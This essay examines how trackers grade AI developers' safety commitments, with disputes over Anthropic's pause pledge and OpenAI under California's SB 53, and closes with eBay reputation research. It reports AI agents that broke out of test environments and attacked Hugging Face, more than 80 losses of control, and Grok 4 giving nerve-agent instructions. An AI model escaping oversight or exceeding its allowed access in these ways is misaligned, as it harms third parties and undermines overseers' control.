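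Between the two editions of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, and one Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. The criticism and the higher grade are compatible, because reviewers also found the new framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and credited its plans for outside review. But a reader who treated the grade as a record of kept promises would conclude that Anthropic had become more reliable.

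Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, but still had no published framework by June 2026, so it had clearly broken its promise. The Index's reviewers nevertheless raised its framework grade slightly for signing safety commitments and having a dedicated safety team. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no framework either, but they had not signed at Seoul and so had broken no promise there. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D- for frameworks, and DeepSeek received an F.

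Mistral's objection to its F also confuses whether it is safe with whether it kept its commitments. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argued that the Index penalises developers that publish their model weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable point about Mistral's safety, although customers can also remove controls. It does not explain why Mistral, which signed the commitments at Seoul, has not published a framework.

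A company can publish its framework on time and still break another part of the same agreement. Google updated its framework shortly before the Seoul deadline. Two months later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. A tracker should therefore give a separate verdict on each promise. It can still publish grades for quality and safety, as long as it keeps them in separate columns.

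### Why trackers disagree about the same company

The table sets METR's ungraded list of published frameworks beside the other two trackers' judgements on four companies that signed at Seoul.

| Company | Seoul tracker, February 2025 | METR's list, December 2025 | Index, frameworks, July 2026 | Index, overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B-, the highest grade | Listed | B- | C+ |
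| Meta | Missed at least one component | Listed | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Missed at least one component | Listed | D | F |
| Mistral | Missed at least one component | Not listed | F | F |

Meta and xAI appear to have kept their promise in one tracker and broken it in another, but neither tracker necessarily made a mistake. The Midas Project checked every component of the promise, whereas METR recorded whether a company had published a framework. The trackers also used different dates, and xAI had only a draft framework in February.

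Anthropic's two B- grades do little to confirm each other, because the reviewers in 2026 read a very different document from the one Johnston graded in 2025. The trackers agree most closely on Mistral, where the only question is whether a framework exists.

Trackers disagree more when they grade plans and disclosure. In a July 2025 copy of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. That December, the Institute's reviewers gave all three a D for existential safety. Stein-Perlman scored only how well each company had planned for dangerous capabilities to appear soon, while the Institute's grade also covered safety research and support for outside researchers. For sharing information about risks, he gave xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, while the Institute's reviewers gave both a C in a broader information-sharing domain.

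Agreement between trackers can also be less informative than it looks, because they borrow from each other. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, along with evidence, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates the same frameworks. It also drew on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. The Institute discloses this and leaves the grading to its own reviewers, but an error in the shared evidence could still affect several trackers.

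### Graders who also campaign

The people who run these trackers are not neutral about AI. Johnston has encouraged the public to write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's restructuring plan, and has described the Midas Project's public campaign against Cognition, which makes AI coding agents. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Axios pointed out that several of the Index's reviewers are prominent advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI.

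One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, comes close to having a conflict of interest. She is president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. According to WIRED, Encode and the Midas Project both signed a letter arguing that xAI's poor safety record could trouble investors in its parent company, SpaceX. Revanur may have graded xAI fairly, and a low grade is easy to justify on the evidence. But individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether hers were lower than the other reviewers'.

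The Institute has also built its own aims into the grades. Companies earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the Institute lists among its own projects. The statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. If a reviewer weighted all indicators equally, the survey and the endorsement would each be worth up to 0.07 points of the overall score. Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

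Credit for answering the survey is defensible in a domain about openness, but credit for the statement is much harder to defend, because a company can keep all its promises and still disagree with the Institute about a ban.

In its defence, the Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they used. It also concedes that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments". It invites corrections by email, but its published method has no step in which companies see and contest their draft grades. Johnston's defence is simpler, since he said from the start that his grades were opinionated. A tracker run by people with strong views can still be right, and people without strong views about AI safety may not want to spend months reading safety frameworks. But readers of such a tracker have more need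 to see the wording of each promise, the evidence and the company's reply, so that they can check the verdict.

### Money, lawsuits and burnout

Donors can influence a tracker too. The Future of Life Institute received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and a far larger gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, in 2021. Musk's donation has not visibly helped xAI, the company he founded, whose grade fell to an F. A tracker should still name its donors next to its verdicts, especially when one of them owns a company it grades.

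In 2025, during its court fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including the Midas Project, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case, and that the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with him. Johnston denied that Musk funded the Midas Project.

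A company being sued by a billionaire has a legitimate reason to ask whether he is paying its critics. But answering a broad demand for documents takes a far larger share of a small nonprofit's budget than of OpenAI's, and the risk of receiving one could discourage other trackers from publishing harsh verdicts. A tracker can prepare by publishing its list of donors and setting aside money for legal advice. Neither step would have prevented these subpoenas, but a public list would have answered part of the question about funding.

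Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and without funding, and it ended without any lawsuit. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", the site's most visible feature, and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute. In the discussion of *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he explained that his original goal had involved getting attention, which he had not been on track to get. A commenter replied that he could probably get it if he found an institutional home.

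Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, according to a notice on a copy of it, which added that he might return or hand it to someone else. By the end of that year, he described his work as researching donation opportunities. The Institute was still using his list of safety research in 2026 and had to add the later papers itself. Promises about AI can take years to come due, so a tracker that depends on one unpaid person is likely to stop before many of those promises can be judged.

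### Did the grades change what companies did?

The best evidence that the Index has had an effect is that companies answer its survey. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest at first, that more than half now take part, and that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He is describing his own project, and he gave no example of a decision that changed.

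Participation has also stopped growing. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for the Institute that five companies had taken part "for the first time", although at least one of them, xAI, had answered before. Fortune (2025) reported that these were five of the eight companies graded that December. In 2026, five of nine took part, because xAI dropped out and at least one other company began answering. Answering also earns credit on the Index, so it shows that some companies care about their grade, or at least about being seen to cooperate, but not that they became safer.

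Companies have also improved their frameworks, and Meta's grades rose as a result. But the Future of Life Institute itself notes that the updates came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A company legally required to publish a framework would probably have done so without being graded.

The timing of xAI's actions suggests, but does not prove, that outside criticism influenced them. xAI published its framework three months after the Midas Project drew attention to the missed date, and a month after the criticism of Grok 4. Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 would still explain how to make a nerve agent the week after xAI claimed to have safeguards, and that it refused a week later. AI Lab Watch had received no reply from xAI, so he could not tell whether his criticism contributed to the change.

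In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston considered how public pressure can backfire. He asked what campaigners should do "when companies are making progress, but not enough", and admitted that he wasn't sure. Grades make this problem worse when they combine promises with overall safety, because a company that keeps a difficult promise and still gets an F has little reason to make another. A separate "kept" verdict would give the company some credit without hiding its poor safety grade.

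## Two disputes over whether a promise was broken

One doubtful judgement can change the verdict on a single promise from "kept" to "broken", though it would barely move a letter grade that averages dozens of judgements. Two such verdicts were disputed publicly in 2026. In the first case, Anthropic openly rewrote its promise to pause, and critics accused it of going back on its word. In the second, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework, and OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. This dispute was also about the law, because California had by then made such frameworks legally binding.

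### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise, "we commit to pause", made no exception for what competitors were doing. Since the February 2026 revision, the promise has depended on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it has to delay only while it believes it has "a significant lead".

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards are not ready. The 2023 text required Anthropic to stop. The current text still requires that if no rival is close, but if a rival is about to release a similar model with weak safeguards, Anthropic has promised only to strongly consider stopping.

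Anthropic's main reason was the danger of pausing alone while less careful developers carried on. It also argued that its tests were ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards.

The critics answer that Anthropic knew in 2023 that pausing would mean losing ground to rivals. A promise to stop matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. The new wording removes the obligation in that situation.

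Both sides may be right. Stopping alone could be a bad policy, and the loss of the promise could still be serious.

Other developers have loosened their pledges too. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change. Anthropic had reserved a similar right in a footnote to its 2024 policy. If every developer had such a clause, a single careless release could allow all of them to relax their safeguards.

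### When an amendment counts as a breach

Whether Anthropic changed its promise or broke it depends first on whether the condition for a pause had already been met. No public evidence shows that it had, but Anthropic found its own capability levels hard to apply, so the condition could have been met without anyone, including Anthropic, being able to tell. The entry should still say "changed", because "broke" is a more serious accusation and needs stronger evidence. It should also note that nobody may be able to tell whether the condition had been met.

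Judging an amendment by its timing alone is also too lenient. Suppose a developer promises to stop when a model scores 80 on some test, then drops the promise after its models score 60, 70 and then 78. It amended the promise before the condition was met, as would a developer that reconsidered at 20, but most people would judge the two very differently. A tracker can show this difference by recording the latest test results alongside the date of the amendment.

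Notice matters because outsiders can't plan around a promise that a company may drop without telling them. Anthropic did well to announce the revision, give reasons and keep the old versions online, but the new policy took effect the same day, which left employees, customers and governments no time to respond. If a company promised 90 days' notice before weakening any commitment, they would have that time, and a tracker could easily check whether the company gave the notice.

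Giving notice does not always excuse someone from a promise. For example, a borrower who announces on the due date that he will not repay has still broken his promise.

It also matters whether other people acted on the promise. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that isn't backed by a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The person who made the promise must have had reason to expect others to act on it, those people must have acted on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of Anthropic's pledge might have a moral complaint of this kind, as might a legislator who voted against regulation because the companies already had policies.

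Such reliance is hard to prove, because people rarely take a job or cast a vote for one reason. Anthropic had also revised the policy several times before 2026, so a careful reader would have expected further revisions. Reliance is therefore a better reason for critics to be disappointed than for a tracker to rate the promise "broken". A tracker can still record reliance where there is evidence of it, for instance if a company cited its pledge when it argued against a law.

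The strongest case of reliance may instead involve the promise that Anthropic and others made to governments at Seoul not to go ahead with a model whose risks exceeded their thresholds. Anthropic can't change a joint promise by itself, as it can its own policy, and the Seoul text has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. If Anthropic went ahead in the situation that its new policy allows for, it could still break the Seoul promise. A tracker should therefore keep a separate entry for that promise, with its original wording.

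### What California's law requires

California has made part of this question a legal one for the largest developers. The state's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Most of its duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance.

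SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules and change them. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law therefore allows an open revision like Anthropic's, but forbids a company from publishing one framework and following another.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. Customers, rivals and trackers can only complain to the attorney general's office. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The fine alone would rarely outweigh the gain from releasing a major model early.

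As Ziosi (2026) describes the law in *Trust but Verify*, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they hold much of the expertise, and it gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Ziosi argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Without that capacity, the state would have to rely on the companies' own accounts, much as a tracker does.

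### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI considers a model at that level capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking.

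*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires. The framework requires them for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the safeguards. In the model's system card, it said they apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify it.

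The two sides therefore disagreed about a single condition. Write *C* for high cyber capability and *A* for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project read the rule as

*C* → safeguards,

while OpenAI read it as

*C* and *A* → safeguards.

Altman had already confirmed *C*. If OpenAI released the model without the safeguards, it kept its promise only if *A* (autonomy) was part of the rule and the model lacked it. A reader who gave OpenAI's interpretation a 50% chance of being right, and was 80% sure that the model lacked autonomy, would put the chance that OpenAI kept its promise at 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI's position was less likely to be right than either of the two claims it depended on.

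The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. As Nolan describes the framework, high cybersecurity risk is enough to require the safeguards, and OpenAI had to rely on another document for the second condition. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, agreed, saying the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", though Encode has campaigned alongside the Midas Project and is not neutral.

OpenAI's reading is not absurd, however. Safeguards against a model that secretly pursues its own goals matter most if the model can act alone for a long time, and an honest drafter could easily leave out that condition because it seemed obvious.

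The evidence on autonomy was no clearer. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason for doubt, but a benchmark score does not show how a model would behave over days of unsupervised work.

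When a contract is ambiguous, courts often interpret it against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. A tracker could adopt the same rule. It would sometimes mark an honest company's promise as broken, and companies may respond by promising less. But the alternative is worse, because a company could then escape almost any promise by explaining afterwards what it meant. A tracker that follows the published text should lean towards "broken" for GPT-5.3-Codex and print OpenAI's interpretation next to the verdict.

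OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. The record would then have shown that the promise had changed. Instead, OpenAI clarified the rule in the report released with the model, when the rule's condition, on the plain reading, had already been met. Tyler Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little beyond following a plan that the company chose itself.

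### A headline and its correction

Fortune changed its article on the day it appeared. According to its update note, it moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation, and added a clarification about the system card. Fortune did not say whether OpenAI had asked for any of the changes.

The correction was sensible, because an early reader who saw only a headline could have taken an allegation for a finding. Many more people see a headline than open a tracker's page, so printing the company's reply at the bottom of the entry is not enough if the tracker's press release omits it. The tracker could put the accusation and the denial in the same sentence, so that a reporter in a hurry copies both.

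### Risk tiers missing from three releases

The next accusation was much easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would place the model in a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require particular precautions.

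OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned a tier. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Fortune that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices align with particular regulations. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

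The reply works better for some categories than for others. A reader can learn a good deal about how dangerous Astra is as a hacking tool from a "critical" rating, even though OpenAI promised to use a different scale. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, so an assessment under it cannot cover that risk. Two months before Astra's release, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. A tracker should give each category its own verdict and mark loss of control as the clearest failure.

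OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally and left them out of the system cards. That would weaken the charge that it skipped the assessments but would not fully answer it, because SB 53 requires companies to summarize the assessments and their results when they release a model. OpenAI could settle the factual part of the dispute by publishing the tiers and the dates it assigned them.

Its reply also raises the question of which document contains the promise. In February the dispute was about the Preparedness Framework, and by September OpenAI had a second framework for legal purposes. A company with two overlapping documents can cite whichever suits it better. A tracker should save both, record which one the company has designated under SB 53, and ask it in writing which takes priority if they conflict.

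Even the maximum fine is unclear. If each release counts as one violation, it is $3 million. If each missing category counts separately, three releases with four missing categories each would be 12 violations, and the maximum would be $12 million. Neither amount would matter much to OpenAI, but a public finding that it had broken a safety law might.

Neither allegation has led to such a finding. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally respond this way, but it means the people running a tracker may have to leave an entry marked as disputed for months without knowing whether anyone with legal powers is investigating.

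### California sues over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but over a different event. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, traced Bonta's investigation to that attack. Nothing public links the suit to the Midas Project's complaints.

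In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that those assurances were misleading and that the company had "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

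His first legal ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His second is public nuisance, a much older idea that covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, such as polluting a river. A court can order whoever is responsible for the nuisance to end it.

Only the first ground, the Unfair Competition Law, depends much on what OpenAI said. A laboratory that endangered the public could be a nuisance even if it had never promised anything. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a misleading statement can be enough if the state proves that it was likely to deceive people, whether or not anybody relied on it. Reliance is therefore less of an obstacle for Bonta than it would be for the engineer who took a job at Anthropic.

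The alleged deception also differs from an ordinary broken promise, because a company that describes safeguards it does not have misleads people from the start, while a company that breaks a promise may have meant it at the time. Such deception is also easier to punish under the law. A sentence like "we monitor our models during testing" can be both a claim that a practice already exists and a commitment to continue it, so trackers should keep dated copies of such sentences as well as promises about the future.

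The penalties could also be larger. The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could bring the total to $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for a single violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the total could be far higher. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works. He wants it to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

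The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, possibly because of a gap in SB 53. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) wrote, citing Politico, that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI deserves credit for both the disclosure and the request, although the requested change would not apply to an attack that had already happened.

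OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general's office.

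The charge of deception depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own testing. Constantin noted that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, which is a fair point about whom the state should sue but does not answer that charge. The repairs made since July do not answer it either, though a judge may consider them when deciding what to order.

The case is at an early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter. Until a court rules or OpenAI admits the facts, a tracker should list the suit as an allegation and base its own verdicts on the evidence.

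### Other legal routes

Private groups cannot sue under SB 53, but some are suing under the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy organisations ask a San Francisco court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They open with the dangers of the technology and the companies' own warnings about it, and put much less weight on particular broken promises. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs must show that the practice they complain of cost them money or property.

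A company can also make its promise directly to a regulator. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California Attorney General Bonta so that it could restructure. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described the result as concessions that would ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized". A signed agreement gives the regulator a text to enforce and makes clear who was relying on the promise.

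Some of its terms are easy to judge. One gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation a year to appoint one more director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", because nine of the foundation's 11 directors sat on both boards.

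The verdict on this promise should be "kept". The campaigners may be right that two is too few, but that is a criticism of what Bonta agreed to. Other terms are harder to judge. The memorandum also requires the foundation to give its safety committee proper staff and resources, and people can disagree about what is proper. The campaigners point to four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years. This is relevant to whether OpenAI takes safety seriously, but it is weak evidence about the committee's budget.

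The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission may find things that no tracker could, but its demand is not evidence that either company broke a promise.

### Who can obtain the evidence

The disputes lasted partly because the people who wanted to judge the companies had no access to their internal information. The table compares the information each possible judge can obtain.

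| Who judges | Evidence within reach | What happened in the OpenAI disputes |
|---|---|---|
| The company | All its own records | Its internal advisers judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy |
| A tracker | Public documents, saved copies and voluntary replies | The Midas Project found no risk tiers for three releases |
| The press | The same, plus interviews and leaks | Fortune obtained OpenAI's answer to both allegations |
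| A regulator | Internal documents and answers, through subpoenas | OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, according to Bonta |
| A court | Documents and sworn testimony, with penalties for refusal | No ruling by late November 2026 |

The company knows the most about whether it kept its promise, but it also has the strongest reason to conclude that it did. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may well have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. OpenAI could make its judgement more credible by letting an independent evaluator see the evidence and publish a conclusion.

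Trackers and reporters cannot compel a company to do anything. Their main advantage is speed. The Midas Project, for example, made its first accusation within days of the model's release. Reporters also have some leverage, because a company that ignores a tracker's email will usually reply to a magazine like Fortune. Both can do well on questions like the risk tiers, where the relevant documents are public, but do badly on questions like autonomy, where they are not.

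A regulator can find out much more than a tracker can. OpenAI reportedly admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which no tracker could have worked out from system cards. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena on the company at the end of September.

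Even so, Bonta complains in the lawsuit that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. That is hard to reconcile with Pusateri's account that the company has engaged constructively with the office. Outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate without seeing the correspondence. In any case, a regulator that meets resistance has to ask a judge to enforce its subpoena.

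Regulators have interests too. Bonta, California's attorney general, is an elected politician who negotiated the 2025 agreement that was supposed to put safety first at OpenAI, which gives him a reason to appear tough on the company now. A tracker should treat his complaint as one side's account, as it would a company's blog post, although his interests don't make his evidence wrong.

A court has the strongest powers, and litigation can bring out facts that nobody planned to publish. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from Elon Musk's suit against Altman revealed that OpenAI executives and directors held personal stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI. But courts are slow, and they rule only on the questions the parties bring. A judge could find that OpenAI misled the public about its test environment without deciding what "high" cyber capability required in February.

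The parties may also settle without admitting anything, as companies often do. A tracker should then record the terms, add any documents the case has made public, and change its verdict only if those documents justify it. If the settlement includes new promises about testing, each needs its own entry, quoted exactly from the court's order.

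## Seller ratings on eBay and other marketplaces

An eBay buyer usually pays a stranger before the goods arrive and has to trust the seller to send what the listing described. To make this safer, eBay lets buyers and sellers rate each other. In the early 2000s, each side of a sale could give the other a positive, neutral or negative rating. Beside each seller's name, eBay showed the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

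Marketplaces collect millions of seller ratings, so economists can measure how much a good record is worth and how often people are afraid to report a bad experience. Nobody can yet measure either for AI developers.

### What a good record is worth

Sellers with better ratings often get higher prices, but they may also write better listings or sell better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Coauthor John Swanson, an established postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating, created seven new seller identities and prepared 200 matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards. He listed one randomly chosen lot from each pair under his own name and the other under a new identity.

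Swanson sold 63% of the lots he listed under his own name and 56% of those he listed under the new names. The researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots under his own name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to 19% more. Part of the premium may have come from former customers, who bid more often on the lots under Swanson's own name.

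Even a premium of $1.20 can keep a seller honest, because he collects it on every sale. A dealer who expects to sell another 1,000 lots would lose about $1,200 if he lost his reputation, far more than the $15 he could gain by cheating one buyer.

An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, and it may gain a great deal by breaking a promise about one of them. Its customers also have less reason than eBay buyers to pay extra for a company that keeps its promises. An eBay buyer who chooses a reliable seller protects himself, but the victims of a biological attack planned with an AI model may never have used the model. The people who run a tracker of AI promises therefore can't count on ordinary customers to punish a bad record. They should write for people with other reasons to care, such as regulators, insurers and the company's own staff.

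### One bad mark in a short record

The researchers then tested how a few bad ratings would affect a new seller. They bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative ratings for each, complaining that the goods were not as described or in worse condition. Swanson listed 35 more matched pairs, with one lot in each pair sold under an identity with negative ratings and the other under one without. The sellers with negative ratings sold 14 lots and the others sold 16. The researchers found no measurable difference in what buyers were willing to pay, although with so few pairs they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

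Buyers probably should have cared about a single neutral or negative rating. In data from one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no bad ones received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their sales. The rate was 2.5% for similar sellers with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating.

Resnick and his co-authors suspected that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which barely differed between the sellers, and never clicked through to the individual ratings. They cited a study by Luis Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu that found the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it beside the score in 2003.

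Every AI developer has a short record, so a single broken promise can tell readers a lot, and a tracker should display it where they can see it without clicking. But a short record is a poor basis for an overall reliability score. Suppose an eBay seller has satisfied 1,800 of 2,000 buyers and a developer has kept 9 of 10 promises, so both have a 90% success rate. If each case were an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval would run from 89% to 91% for the seller, but from about 55% to nearly 100% for the developer.

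Promises also vary much more than postcard sales do. Even for online marketplaces, Hui, Klein and Stahl note in *Learning from Online Ratings* (2024) that it is unclear how many transactions it takes for ratings to reveal what a seller is like. A tracker with ten verdicts should show all ten and leave out the percentage.

### Fear of retaliation

eBay sellers could answer a negative rating with one of their own until May 2008, when eBay stopped them from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries for signs of such retaliation. When both sides left ratings, the correlation between them was 0.88 if the seller rated second and 0.35 if the buyer did. When both ratings were bad, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time.

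Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the transactions in which both sides left ratings. Fear of retaliation did more damage, because it led unhappy buyers to stay silent or wait for the seller to rate first.

The researchers compared two remedies. In a blind system, neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or the deadline has passed. In a one-sided system, the buyer can give the seller an additional rating that the seller can't answer. RentACoder, a website for hiring programmers, had switched to a blind system in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers also received fewer ratings.

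To compare the remedies under equal conditions, Bolton and his co-authors had 192 students trade in a laboratory for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for a good, and the seller saw the price before choosing a quality from 0 to 100%. Some students used eBay's old system, some used a blind version, and the rest used the old system with an extra one-sided rating.

Under the old system, traders achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. The one-sided rating increased these gains by 27% and the blind system by 16%, though the second increase could easily have been due to chance. Ratings also became more informative. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the old system and about 80% under either alternative.

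eBay introduced one-sided ratings in the spring of 2007, on the researchers' advice. Buyers could now rate four aspects of a sale from 1 to 5, in addition to leaving the old public rating. Sellers saw only the averages, and only after they had received at least ten ratings. Among buyers whose detailed ratings averaged 1, about 15% still left a positive public rating. They had good reason to be cautious. Sellers gave a negative rating to 47% of the buyers who were equally harsh in public, but to only 0.4% of those who hid their complaint in the detailed ratings.

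AI developers don't rate their trackers, but they have other ways to retaliate. They can demand documents in court, as OpenAI did with the Midas Project, or stop giving an outside evaluator early access to their models. eBay's remedy would be hard to copy because it relies on having so many raters that a seller can't tell which of them left a bad rating. A developer could probably guess which of seven reviewers, or which of three former employees, had criticised it.

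A version of the blind system is more practical. Several evaluators could reach their verdicts separately and publish them on the same day, so the company could not punish the first critic as a warning to the others.

### Buyers who leave without complaining

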